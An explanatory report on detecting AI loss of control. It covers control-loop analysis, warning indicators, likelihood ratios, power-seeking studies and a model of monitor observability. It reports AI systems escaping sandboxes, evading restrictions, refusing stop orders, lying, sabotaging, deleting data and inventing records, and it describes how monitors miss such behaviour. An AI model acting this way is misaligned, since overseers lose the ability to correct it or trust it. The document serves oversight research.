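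STPA has four steps. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They draw the loops, look for orders that could be unsafe, and then work out why somebody might give such an order, or why a good order might have no effect. An order can be unsafe in four ways, which in the data-centre example would look like this:

- Staff don't stop an agent when they should.
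- They stop an agent that was doing no harm, and something that depended on it fails.
- They stop the right agent too late.
- They stop it and then start it again too soon.

Three of the four involve people doing too little or acting at the wrong time. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) expect timing to be especially hard to get right because AI can act much faster than the people in charge of it.

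One table lists ways AI could break a simple loop. It was tried on a single invented case, in which an intelligence agency has an AI agent read the chats of terrorism suspects and flag any that suggest a planned bombing. Human overseers check samples of the flagged and unflagged chats, and compare the flags with threats they learn about from other sources. If something looks wrong, they can update the agent, change the terms it looks for or stop using it.

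Barrett and colleagues found possible failures throughout the loop. The overseers may come to depend on the agent and keep using it despite its mistakes, or miscalculate its error rate from their samples. Approval for a change may take so long that suspects have already changed their code words. Developers may have trained the agent to value privacy so highly that it doesn't flag chats if doing so would identify someone. The feedback can also fail if the agent can predict which chats the overseers will sample, because it may behave well on those and ignore orders on the rest.

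In a stranger failure, the agent discovers patterns that predict bombings better than the terms its overseers chose, and starts using those patterns instead. The overseers notice that it is skipping chats that contain the terms and order it to go back to using them, which makes the agent *more* likely to miss a bomb. Anyone who treats disobedience as a sign of takeover would raise an alarm here, but it would be safer to ask the agent why it had changed.

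The people who designed the table ran this demonstration on a hypothetical system. It shows that the method can identify plausible failures, but not that these failures will occur. Barrett and colleagues didn't compare the method with others or claim that it finds every hazard. They cite a separate study by Simon Mylius, who applied STPA to a scenario in which an AI coding agent plants hidden weaknesses in software. He found that STPA can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss.

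The loop they studied is also simple, with human controllers and a system already in use. They left out groups of AI agents, AI that changes its own training, and controllers that are partly AI. These arrangements matter most for Apollo Research's map, and it is not yet known whether the method can handle them.

Its account of slow decay may be its most useful contribution to early warning. Leveson observed that controls often weaken while nothing goes wrong, because a quiet period makes people complacent and their understanding of the system becomes outdated. Weaknesses accumulate until some event exposes several at once. Regular audits, and checks whenever something in the system changes, can find these weaknesses beforehand. A lack of audits is therefore also a warning sign. A data-centre company that used to review one change in ten and now reviews one in a hundred has moved along the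 pathway, even if its agents have behaved perfectly.

STPA can improve a chain of steps that has probabilities attached, although it gives none itself and some researchers argue that conventional probability estimates don't suit systems this complex. For each step, an analyst can ask which control loop should have prevented it. If the step is "staff order an agent to stop, and it goes on working", the analyst can ask whether the order arrived, whether the agent accepted that it came from the staff, and whether the staff found out that the agent was still running. Each of these failures would leave a different record to check.

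### Taking one warning apart

The same approach works on a single-sentence warning. In September 2026, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, Amodei asked in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) what a swarm with greater capabilities "but a similar level of *misalignment*" might do. He worried that such a swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" within six to twelve months by building a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the scale would keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

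Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, carried a shorter version, in which swarms could take over the internet as soon as six months from then. The short version leaves out the assumption about misalignment. It also blurs a distinction, since Amodei was describing what a swarm might be *able* to do between March and September 2027. For it to actually happen, at least five conditions would have to hold:

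1. Large groups of agents still sometimes act together against their instructions.
2. They can break into most kinds of system on the internet, including well-defended ones.
3. Such a group gets onto the open internet.
4. It keeps operating after its developer tries to shut it down.
5. Defenders can't clean and repair machines as fast as the agents hijack them.

There is already evidence that agents act together in ways nobody intended. Amodei describes the Hugging Face agents attacking targets unrelated to their task and sacrificing themselves for the group. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, add that OpenAI agents used an old wiki site to communicate despite restrictions. However, according to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), testers had deliberately removed safeguards in all of the summer's incidents.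 The evidence to look for is the same behaviour in newer models with their normal safeguards on. Outsiders would struggle to see it, which is one reason to support Amodei's proposal that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. By November, Anthropic had begun working with some, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

Evidence about breaking in would come from tests on sealed-off copies of real networks. A swarm getting into one company would be much weaker evidence than a swarm getting into banks, phone networks and government systems with different software and defenders. Amodei expects rapid improvement because AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly by helping to build its own successors. Peter Slattery, a research scientist at MIT, told ABC News that there was a lot of uncertainty about how feasible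 this feedback loop is. If it is weaker than Amodei thinks, the predicted date would be later, but the rest of the warning could still be right.

Agents have reached the open internet. OpenAI's models escaped a sealed test environment, while people had given Anthropic's and Meta's models internet access, on purpose or by accident. A similar case in ordinary commercial use would be stronger evidence that this condition will hold in 2027, since testers can change how they run tests.

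When *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) sorted the incidents in October, agents had broken into systems and out of test environments, but nobody had yet seen a swarm escape fully and outlast its developer's attempts to stop it. A fairly simple sign to look for is whether the hijacked machines go quiet when the developer switches off all its agents. If they do, the swarm depended on the developer's computers. If they carry on, something is running elsewhere.

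The last condition depends on defenders, who record how long they take to fix a weakness and how soon attackers use it. Sourbut notes that cyberattacks already cost trillions of dollars a year but are still largely manageable because defenders keep finding and patching weaknesses. Warning signs would be repairs falling behind attacks and machines being hijacked again soon after someone has cleaned them. Better AI helps both attackers and defenders, and Amodei expects the same systems to be among the best tools for defence.

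Two of the five conditions have therefore held at least once in tests. The other three are about breaking in, surviving shutdown and outpacing defenders. Suppose each of these has a 50% chance. The chance of all three would be 12.5% if they were independent and 50% if they always occurred together. The actual figure is probably in between, because greater capability would make all three more likely. Finding out how closely they are connected could change the estimate more than careful work on any one of them.

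Even if all five conditions were met, they might not lead to an AI takeover. Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage is less than the trillion in Carlsmith's fourth claim, and he gave only a 40% chance that even a trillion dollars in damage would grow into permanent loss of human power. A pathway from Amodei's botnet to takeover needs at least one more step, in which people find they can't rebuild or do without the systems they have lost. Counting the hospitals, banks and power companies that could still operate after a week offline might reveal signs of that step now.

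Amodei also argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on what developers and governments do, so it isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. If they respond to his warning, the probabilities in the chain should fall. If September 2027 passed without incident, the usual doubt would therefore remain about whether the warning was false or had worked. Tests of how many kinds of system the agents could break into would help to resolve that doubt, if somebody had run them in time.

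## Choosing signs to watch for and weighing what each one tells

In the data-centre example, the fourth step of the pathway is that copies of an agent appear on machines the company doesn't own. Signs of this could include a hosting bill that no member of staff recognises, or a server that keeps contacting an AI company when its owner thinks it is idle. Because nobody can watch for "copies" in general, an analyst has to work out which specific observations like these a step would produce, and then how worrying each would be.

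### From a step to an indicator

To turn a step into an indicator, the analyst asks what must be true for the step to happen, what trace that leaves, who can see it, and how long before the point of no return it appears.

A copy of an agent has to run on somebody's computer, which uses electricity and usually costs money. If it relies on a model too large for that computer, it must also send requests to a company that runs the model. The hosting firm, the model company and whoever pays the bills will therefore have records. The public can see much less, perhaps only the open registers of internet addresses and security certificates. This sign also comes late, because once copies are running elsewhere, the company they came from can't stop them by switching off its own machines.

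The second step, in which staff stop reading the agents' changes, would show up much sooner. People who approve changes without reading them do it quickly, so the company's approval log would contain many decisions that took seconds. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) mentions military officers who approved an AI targeting system's output in as little as 20 seconds. A company that found such quick approvals in its log could still hire more reviewers. But the sign is weak, because many companies approve things carelessly and never lose control of anything.

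### How far a sign should move an estimate

The usual measure of a sign's strength is its likelihood ratio: how much more probable the sign is if the pathway is under way than if it is not. It multiplies the odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before anyone looks for the sign, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Someone who gives a pathway a 5% chance of being under way has prior odds of 1 to 19.

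Suppose a common sign would appear in 80% of dangerous worlds, where the pathway is under way, and in 40% of safe ones, where it isn't. Its likelihood ratio is 2, so seeing it raises the odds of being in a dangerous world from 1:19 to 2:19, a probability of about 10%. A rare sign might appear in only 30% of dangerous worlds and 3% of safe ones. Its likelihood ratio is 10, so seeing it would raise the same starting odds to 10:19, a probability of about 34%.

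| Starting from 5% | Common sign | Rare sign |
|---|---|---|
| Appears in dangerous worlds | 80% | 30% |
| Appears in safe worlds | 40% | 3% |
| Likelihood ratio if it appears | 2 | 10 |
| Estimate if it appears | about 10% | about 34% |
| Likelihood ratio if it doesn't | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Estimate if it doesn't | about 2% | about 4% |

The rare sign is stronger evidence of danger when it appears, even though it would never appear in most dangerous worlds. Its absence is therefore only weak evidence of safety, like the absence of a step that a Cold War enemy might or might not have taken. The absence of the common sign is more reassuring. A watch list probably needs both kinds of sign, and its users need to know which are which.

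If the common and rare signs are independent within each kind of world, their likelihood ratios multiply to 20, and seeing both raises the estimate from 5% to about 51%. But if a user posts a worrying conversation with an AI, a newspaper reports it, and somebody enters it in an incident database, all three records describe the same event, and an analyst who multiplies a likelihood ratio for each will be far too alarmed.

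The arithmetic is easy once someone has the percentages, but they are much harder to get for AI takeover, which has never happened. Most work on signs so far has produced lists, ratings and a few measured rates, each of which provides only some of the inputs to the formula.

### Twelve traces and their ratings

Bollinger and her coauthors wrote their study for Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce and published it in June 2026. They wanted to know how much people outside AI companies and intelligence services could detect with methods that investigators already use on criminals and hostile states. They interviewed 14 experts, including cybersecurity specialists, AI engineers and people who investigate weapons programmes from public sources.

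They started from two threat models. In one, which can be called escape, an agent gets out of its developer's control and gathers computing power, money and other resources. In their example, an agent inside an AI company's research systems uses increasing amounts of computing power over several weeks. By the time researchers notice and try to isolate it, copies are already running elsewhere.

In the other, which can be called drift, an institution gives an agent access to important systems and the agent goes beyond its remit while doing its job. Their example is a defence ministry that uses AI to manage its supplies. The system pursues only the efficiency targets it was given, but over six months it makes purchasing and routing decisions that commanders never intended, and explains them well enough to satisfy the people who ask. The ministry discovers the problem during a war, when forward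 positions run short of supplies.

As of June, Bollinger and colleagues thought that escape required abilities that AI systems had not fully demonstrated, while drift required no new abilities, so they recommended that near-term monitoring focus more on drift. They identified 12 traces and rated each by how feasible it is to detect and how much it would reveal.

| Trace | Threat model | Feasibility | Value |
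|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations posted by users in which an AI defies or manipulates people | Both | High | High |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task needs | Both | High | High |
| Network traffic to companies that run large models | Escape | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that obscure how much a system is doing | Drift | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections or copies | Escape | Low, or high with regulators' access | High |
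| Purchasing, budget and regulatory records that show an institution changing course | Drift | High | Medium |
| Activity in public code repositories, and leaks from unapproved AI tools | Both | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | Both | High | Medium |
| A supplier's security record before its agent goes into use | Drift | Medium | Medium |
| Recurring habits in how agents set up websites and servers | Escape | Medium | Medium |
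| Odd chains of decisions, such as one actor carrying out a whole attack alone | Escape | Medium | Medium |
| Activity without human pauses | Both | Medium | Low |

Investigators can use a trace with high feasibility and low value for screening, to decide where to look more closely. A trace with low feasibility and high value is a reason to give regulators access to private records. The fifth trace in the table is the clearest case, because hosting companies could see the connections and copies but the public mostly can't.

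How much outsiders can see of an agent depends heavily on where it runs. An agent inside a company's own cloud systems is almost invisible to outsiders unless something leaks. A supplier that provides the same agent to hundreds of companies can compare its behaviour across all of them, while each customer sees only its own deployment. An agent that runs on a local machine but uses a remote model sends out traffic that a network operator could notice. One that runs entirely on local hardware leaves almost no trace outside. The most informative records are generally private, so Bollinger and colleagues treat public sources as one layer of monitoring and don't expect them to be enough on their own to detect loss of control reliably.

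One of their interviewees, a cybersecurity director, called monitoring traffic to the companies that run large models "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". The reasoning is that only a few companies can run the most capable models, so an escaped agent that depends on such a model has to contact one of them. In the formula's terms, the sign would appear in most worlds where that kind of escape had happened, but also in nearly every safe world, because ordinary software developers contact the same companies all day. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that traffic volume alone is not a reliable signal. A narrower sign is more useful, such as heavy traffic from a machine that should not be using AI.

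The rating for excessive thoroughness has a different problem, which is that the sign is better for distinguishing an autonomous AI from a person using AI than for distinguishing a dangerous AI from a harmless one. The three experts who assessed behavioural signs agreed that an AI acting alone tends to do far more than it needs to, whereas a human attacker does the minimum. But harmless agents also overdo things. In December 2025, for example, an Amazon coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. A likelihood ratio always compares two specific possibilities, so a sign that is excellent for one comparison may be nearly worthless for another.

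The experts also disagreed about method. Those who assessed behavioural signs favoured anomaly detection, recording what is normal and flagging whatever departs from it. A security engineer who had spent years trying to automate this said "we never really succeeded at that", and had found that lists of known attack patterns worked better. Part of the difficulty is false alarms. Even if only one harmless agent in a thousand set off an alarm, a company with 100,000 agents would get about 100 false alarms every time it checked. Lists of known patterns avoid many of these, but nobody has such a list for AI takeovers.

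Bollinger and colleagues call their ratings working assessments. They had not validated any of the 12 traces on a real case of loss of control, because nobody had confirmed such a case. Their ratings are a reasonable guide to where to look first, but they can't show how worried anyone should be about a trace they find.

### Seven kinds of behaviour

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues started from an agent's behaviour rather than the traces it leaves. They developed their seven indicators through interviews, two simulated crises, and four closed meetings with AI companies, safety researchers and policy experts.

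| Indicator | Meaning | What an observer might find |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing to comply | Gaps in the record of its reasoning, or invented justifications |
| Manipulation | Finding and exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight | Behaviour that changes with how susceptible the person is |
| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs | Different answers in tests and real use, or to different kinds of user |
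| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Old behaviour returning after a safety update |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Seeking access, tools or help beyond what it is allowed | Unexpected connections or requests for permissions |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a wrong goal that looked right in training | Good results in training, then harm in new situations |
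| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becoming less aligned during use | Slow changes in truthfulness or in compliance with safety rules |

According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, all seven behaviours have already appeared in experiments, academic research or real use. If the present world is safe, then all seven can occur in a safe world, and another isolated example should barely change anyone's estimate. A change in how often or where a behaviour occurs could still be informative. The researchers' warning levels therefore depend on how widespread the signs are.

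Some of the indicators also have ordinary causes. Their example of goal misgeneralisation is a chatbot that learns to agree with everyone because users gave high ratings to agreeable answers. This fault could do harm if the chatbot failed to correct a dangerous mistake. But it would also be common in worlds where AI never takes over, so its likelihood ratio for takeover is probably close to 1.

The categories also overlap. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count one incident, in which a coding assistant deleted a database and invented user records, as evidence of deception, self-preservation and scheming, but it should count only once.

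### Which combinations matter

A model that flatters people but can't carry out a plan isn't much of a threat, and neither is a capable model that reliably does what people want. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, therefore looked for combinations. They took the idea from criminology and psychology, where some theories explain harmful acts by a motive, an ability and weak control occurring together. They divided these three factors into 13 aspects:

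- Misaligned motive covers curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, and sycophancy, which means seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety.
- Harm-enabling capability covers acting autonomously, cyberattacks, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Monitoring evasion covers awareness of its own situation, hiding its abilities, deception, persuasion and sabotage of monitoring.

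Huang's team measured the aspects with 29 sets of tests, scored each from 0 to 1, and averaged the scores within each factor. They then multiplied the three averages:

loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

A model that scores 0.5 for motive, 0.6 for capability and 0.4 for evasion has an overall score of 0.12, the product of the three. If better training cuts evasion to 0.1, the overall score falls by three-quarters, to 0.03, whereas an average of the three factors would fall only from 0.5 to 0.4. Multiplying builds in the assumption that all three factors are necessary. The overall score is a way to rank models, not a probability that control will be lost.

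The 13 models that Huang's team tested scored between 0.06 and 0.17. Capability alone didn't determine the ranking. For example, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable, but Gemini was more prone to loss of control in the simulations, and the team attributes the difference to monitoring evasion. Extended reasoning raised the motive scores by 18% to 33% in the Qwen models that the team could run with or without it.

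The results also help separate weak signs from potentially strong ones. Awareness of the situation averaged 0.71 across models, while sabotage averaged 0.21 and hiding abilities 0.18. Since most current models can tell when something is monitoring them, finding this in another model is weak evidence that it is dangerous. Sabotage is rarer, so it could be stronger evidence, although no one knows how common it would be in a model that was heading toward a takeover.

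To test whether the score could predict anything, Huang and colleagues built 20 simulated scenarios with 20 variations each, for a total of 400 cases. In some, an agent competed with other agents for computing power, and in others it hid a second goal from its supervisors. A case counted as a failure only if the agent completed the harmful task and a separate AI monitor missed it.

Models with higher scores failed more often. Differences in the score accounted for about 70% of the variation in the models' average failure rates (a correlation of 0.84). When the team looked at individual scenarios as well as models, this fell to about a third (a correlation of 0.57). The score is therefore better at predicting which models will fail often than which scenarios they will fail in.

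The word "predict" needs some care here because the published examples push the agent towards the harmful act. In one, the agent's instructions tell it to keep a secret copy of malicious software it is supposed to destroy. In another, the instructions describe shutting down competitors as normal practice on that server. Failing these tests is useful evidence that a model will go along with bad instructions and get past a monitor, but it doesn't show that the model would do either without encouragement. The scenarios were also built from the same aspects as the score, so some correlation was likely. Huang and colleagues say that more realistic simulations are still needed.

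Multiplying the scores could also hide drift. The supply system in the defence ministry does not seek power, and it may make no effort to escape monitoring because nobody is checking it properly. Its motive and evasion scores could both be close to zero, which would keep its overall score close to zero even as the ministry steadily lost the ability to manage without it. A low score is more reassuring about escape than about drift, because drift depends as much on the people around the system as on the system.

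### Counting power-seeking in ordinary work

Estimating a likelihood ratio requires knowing how often a sign appears when nobody provokes it. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) measured this for power-seeking, which they define as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what a task needs.

The researchers gave seven AI models the job of system administrator on an isolated Linux computer. A typical task was to create a user account that could read certain files. The model could do only that, or it could also give itself permanent access to the whole machine, which would be convenient later but wasn't necessary. Each run had ten tasks in a single conversation, with up to 25 turns per task, and the model had to write its reasoning with every command.

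The experiment had four conditions. In the baseline, models simply did the work. In the second, they were warned that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70% of the tests. In the third, they were told that people would review their work for shortcuts. In the fourth, they got both messages. With ten runs per model in each condition, the experiment came to 2,800 tasks.

An AI judge read the logs and flagged 51 tasks, or 1.82%, as power-seeking. Human reviewers decided that 11 of these were not power-seeking, leaving 40. After this correction, the rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no other model was above 1.6%. Gemini's figure may be too high, because some of the flagged behaviour looked more like confusion. Gemini could see the names of later tasks in the queue, and sometimes guessed what they involved and started on them without being asked.

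The threat of termination did not increase power-seeking. The judge flagged 7 tasks (1%) when the threat was the only addition, compared with 14 (2%) in the baseline, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

Low rates would mean little if the judge couldn't recognise power-seeking. Azarm and colleagues therefore ran a positive control, a test with a known answer. They explicitly instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and to keep going when told to stop, and the judge flagged all 40 runs. This shows that the judge can catch blatant cases, but not that it can catch subtle ones. The human reviewers checked only a sample of the 2,749 tasks that the judge had passed, and assumed that the rest contained no power-seeking too.

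A single sighting is weak evidence. At a rate of 40 in 2,800, an agent that did 100 such tasks would have about a three in four chance of seeking power at least once, if the tasks were independent. A company that raised the alarm at the first sighting would eventually raise it about nearly every agent it used. It would do better to watch for a rate well above normal and to compare tasks of similar difficulty, since models sought power in 8.7% of tasks that took them 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1% of those they finished within five.

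These figures give only the denominator of the likelihood ratio, and only if the seven models were safe. If a dangerous model would seek power in 14% of the same tasks, each observed instance of power-seeking would have a likelihood ratio of about 10. If a dangerous model would behave well until it had a real opportunity, the ratio could be below 1, and good behaviour would be slight evidence of danger. No experiment on present models can settle which of these assumptions is right.

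Models refused to abandon their task much more often. Partway through some runs, the researchers sent a security alert telling the model to do so, with a code the model had been given at the start. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Azarm and colleagues recorded this as resistance to goal modification and left it out of the power-seeking rates.

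This behaviour fits the description of the third step of the data-centre pathway, in which staff order an agent to stop and it goes on working. But the models gave reasons that a security officer might respect. Claude replied that the alert was probably a trick, because it came as an ordinary user message and someone could have copied the code. GPT-5.2 asked for a signed message. Both were wrong about where the alert came from, but people want an administrator to refuse suspicious orders.

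A better indicator would rule out that explanation. The company could agree on a secure way to give stop orders, check that its agents accept harmless orders sent that way, and then watch for an agent that refuses only the stop orders. Far fewer safe agents would do this, so the likelihood ratio would be much higher.

### The criticism of scheming evidence

Most of the evidence about dangerous behaviour in AI is much less systematic than this. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to find out whether apes could learn human language. It criticises the older research for attributing too many human traits to the animals, relying too heavily on anecdotes and description, and lacking a strong theory. The paper recommends that research on scheming avoid the same mistakes.

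A test of GPT-4 before its release shows the problem with using anecdotes as evidence. GPT-4 needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues include this case among their evidence. It shows that the model could produce a lie that helped it finish a task, but not how often it would lie in that position or whether a small change in the instructions would have stopped it. Without that information, nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio from the case.

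The complaint about attributing human traits to models applies even to careful experiments. Under threat of termination, Claude Opus 4.6 often checked its pass rate and went back to repair earlier tasks when the rate was below 70%. Azarm and colleagues describe this as self-preservation, but the model could equally have been doing what its instructions implied, keeping the rate above 70%. Both descriptions fit the log, but they lead to different expectations about what the model would do without the threshold.

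Bollinger and colleagues reply to part of the criticism. They accept that calling an AI a "threat actor" with "goals" risks treating it as a person, but they use the terms to give investigators a structured vocabulary and say they are making no claim about machine agency. This is a fair defence if readers remember that disclaimer. It doesn't address the worry about anecdotes, and their own highest-rated trace is a collection of conversations that users chose to post. People post surprising conversations far more often than dull ones, so such a collection can show what AI systems sometimes do but not how often.

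A better defence of anecdotes is that a single well-documented case can refute the claim that AI systems never do something, and that investigators often learn what to count by looking at odd cases first. But it is a mistake to stop at anecdotes. The later studies do some of what Summerfield and colleagues ask for. *SysAdmin* has a baseline, a positive control and a count of the tasks in which nothing happened, and the framework of 13 aspects at least states a theory that tests could disprove. The criticism still partly applies to both, because they depend on researchers' judgement of what a model's behaviour means.

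### Choosing questions that could change minds

Experiments can't measure how often a sign would appear in a world heading for takeover, so people have to estimate it, and their estimates differ enormously. *Conditional Trees* (2024) describes a method the Forecasting Research Institute developed for finding the questions whose answers would matter most.

An interviewer asks an expert to name an event in the next few years that would greatly change the expert's estimate of the risk from AI. The expert says how likely the event is, and what their estimate would be if the event happened and if it didn't. The interviewer then asks what would matter next in each case. The answers form a tree in which every branch has a probability.

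How much someone can expect to learn by checking for a sign depends on how likely it is to appear, as well as on how far it would move the estimate. The rare sign from the earlier example has only about a 4% chance of appearing. Most of the time it would be absent and the estimate would slip from 5% to 4%. Across both outcomes, the estimate would move by about 2.6 percentage points on average. The common sign would move it by 3.8 points on average, because whether it will appear is much less certain in advance. The rare sign is still the better alarm, but by this measure, someone who could investigate only one of them would learn more from the common one.

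The institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) and collected 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answers would change their view of whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, the average one from the interviews was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. This result is encouraging, but the panel was small and its members were estimating how their own minds would change.

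In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute used similar questions in an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people who disagreed worked together to find out why. The concerned group, all experts in the field, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Together they looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would be expected to change their estimates the most.

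One of the strongest questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments, but they would take a demonstration seriously. The concerned group would be somewhat reassured if years of progress went by without one. A question can bring the two groups closer to agreement only if the answer could surprise at least one of them. If both expect the same thing and then see it, they will probably go on disagreeing.

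Neither group moved much towards the other's view during the project. They expected one of the best cruxes to close about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between them. A government that waits for a sign that will convince everybody may therefore wait too long. It could instead ask both groups in advance what they would want done if a particular sign appeared. People who disagree about the chance of catastrophe may still agree that an AI found copying itself should be switched off.

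## A mathematical model of losing control, and the signals it predicts

Nobody can count how often a warning sign appears in worlds heading for AI takeover, but a computer can simulate such worlds. It can run equations for how people keep or lose control of AI hundreds of times under different assumptions, and record what observers in each run would have seen along the way.

In 2026, EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, published equations of this kind, developed mainly by David Johnston. They are a proof of concept for one component of an early warning system, a forecast of where AI development is heading on its present course. The equations model whether the AI labour that goes into building new AI stays mostly cooperative with human oversight.

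### Two pools of labour

AI systems already do some of the work of building their successors, such as writing training code, preparing data and checking results. EleutherAI divides this work into two pools. Uncooperative work is behaviour that a sufficiently mature later audit would flag as misbehaviour and that tends to reproduce itself in later systems. Cooperative work would pass the audit and also tends to reproduce itself. EleutherAI counts tasks rather than AI systems, so a system that misbehaves on one task in twenty contributes 5% of its work to the uncooperative pool.

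EleutherAI uses the term "leakage" for uncooperative work that arises by accident. In the data-centre example, a well-behaved agent might write a training exercise that rewards its successors for closing fault reports quickly, and the successors might learn to close them without fixing anything. Human developers make such mistakes too. Leakage only makes AI less cooperative, because carelessness is unlikely to make it more cooperative.

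Uncooperative work can also lead to more uncooperative work, which is called self-propagation. Some of this happens because new systems inherit the data, tools and habits of old ones. Some could be deliberate, as when Agent-4 in *AI 2027* plans to make its successor serve Agent-4.

People and cooperative AI counter misbehaviour by monitoring for it and fixing what they find. Uncooperative AI works on evading the monitors. Misbehaviour also becomes easier to miss even when no one hides it, because AI takes on larger and less familiar jobs that existing monitors weren't built for.

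### The equations

EleutherAI measures time by the growth of AI labour. One unit is the time AI labour takes to grow by a factor of *e* (about 2.72), or roughly 1.4 doublings. EleutherAI estimates that AI labour doubles every five months, so a unit is about seven months.

Using this clock avoids the argument about how fast AI will improve. If progress were faster, the same events and warning signs would come in the same order but over fewer months, so people would have less time to act on the signs.

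In slightly simplified notation, the uncooperative share of AI labour, *u*, changes like this:

u′ = γ × (N − u)

Here u′ is the change in *u* per unit of the clock, and *N* is the uncooperative share of newly produced labour. The turnover rate, γ (gamma), sets how quickly new labour replaces old. If new labour is less cooperative than the existing pool, the pool becomes less cooperative.

The uncooperative share of new production depends on leakage, self-propagation and fixing:

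G = k × (c + h) + r × u

N = (1 − f) × G / (c + h + r × u − δ × f × G)

*G* is the uncooperative labour that would arise if nobody fixed anything. The leakage rate, *k*, applies to the cooperative share of AI labour, *c* = 1 − *u*, and to human labour, *h*, which is measured as a multiple of AI labour. The self-propagation rate is *r*, and *r* = 1 means that uncooperative labour reproduces as well as cooperative labour does. Existing fixes intercept a fraction *f* of *G*. A fraction δ of the intercepted work is lost, for instance when a filter discards it, and retraining turns the rest into cooperative work.

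Nobody can fix a fault before noticing it, so *f* depends on observability, *O*, which is the share of actual misbehaviour that present monitoring catches:

O = m / (m + e)

f = O × ρ / (1 + ρ)

The stock of monitoring is *m*, and the stock of ways for misbehaviour to go unseen is *e* (not the mathematical constant). The fix rate, ρ (rho), is how fast people and cooperative AI fix documented faults. The formula for *f* holds once faults are being reported and fixed at steady rates.

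With EleutherAI's central estimates, *O* is 50% and *f* is 28%. Human labour is currently five times AI labour, and 5% of AI labour is uncooperative. *G* is then 0.062 × 5.95 + 0.05, or about 0.42, and *N* is 5.1%. New AI labour is only slightly more uncooperative than the existing pool, so the uncooperative share barely changes.

If human labour became negligible beside AI labour and nothing else changed, *N* would be 8%. Leakage per unit of labour would stay the same, but human work would no longer dilute the contribution of uncooperative AI. EleutherAI therefore predicts that the trend in observed misbehaviour will bend upward as AI takes over more of the work, unless people put more effort into stopping it.

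### Where the estimates come from

| Quantity | Central estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Observed misbehaviour, O × u | 2.5% | Measurements by OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Observability, O | 50% | Monitoring experiments and cybersecurity records, with a plausible range of 30–90% |
| Actual misbehaviour, u | 5% | 2.5% divided by 50% |
| Leakage, k | 0.062 | Worked backwards from the assumption that today's share is roughly stable |
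| Self-propagation, r | 1 | A starting point with little evidence behind it |
| Fix rate, ρ | 1.27 | Anthropic's audits, where known misbehaviour halves in about four months |
| Evasion advantage | 2 | Judgement that uncooperative AI would put more effort into hiding than others put into finding it |
| Lost share of intercepted work, δ | 0.7 | A rough guess, though the results hardly depend on it |
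| Turnover, γ | 1.75 | A major AI release about every six months |

The fix rate is the best supported, though it comes from audit scores rather than counts of faults. The observed rate is based on real measurements of something slightly different. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a deception rate of 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking in real traffic. That includes lying about which tools it had used, but also sounding more confident in an answer than in its reasoning. An overconfident answer may mislead the person who asked, but it has no obvious way to carry over into the next AI system.

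The other measurement is closer to AI development but comes from simulations. In *Gram*, Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) put Google's Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs that gave them a reason to commit sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. The rate fell close to zero when the researchers made the settings more realistic and removed nudges to misbehave. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a post on the same research, gives the example of a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing the model. Removing one sentence about wiping the model's weights cut sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%.

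The 50% for observability is weaker still. In the experiments EleutherAI relies on, monitors caught between 30% and 90% of agents' hidden side tasks, depending on how much the monitors could see. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has more direct evidence. OpenAI's monitor gave a high severity rating to 97.6% of known severe cases from the company's own use of its agents. OpenAI then removed each case's category from the monitor's instructions to imitate misbehaviour nobody had anticipated. The monitor still flagged 95% of severe cases at some level, but rated fewer than half as severe. Human reviewers mostly read only cases rated severe.

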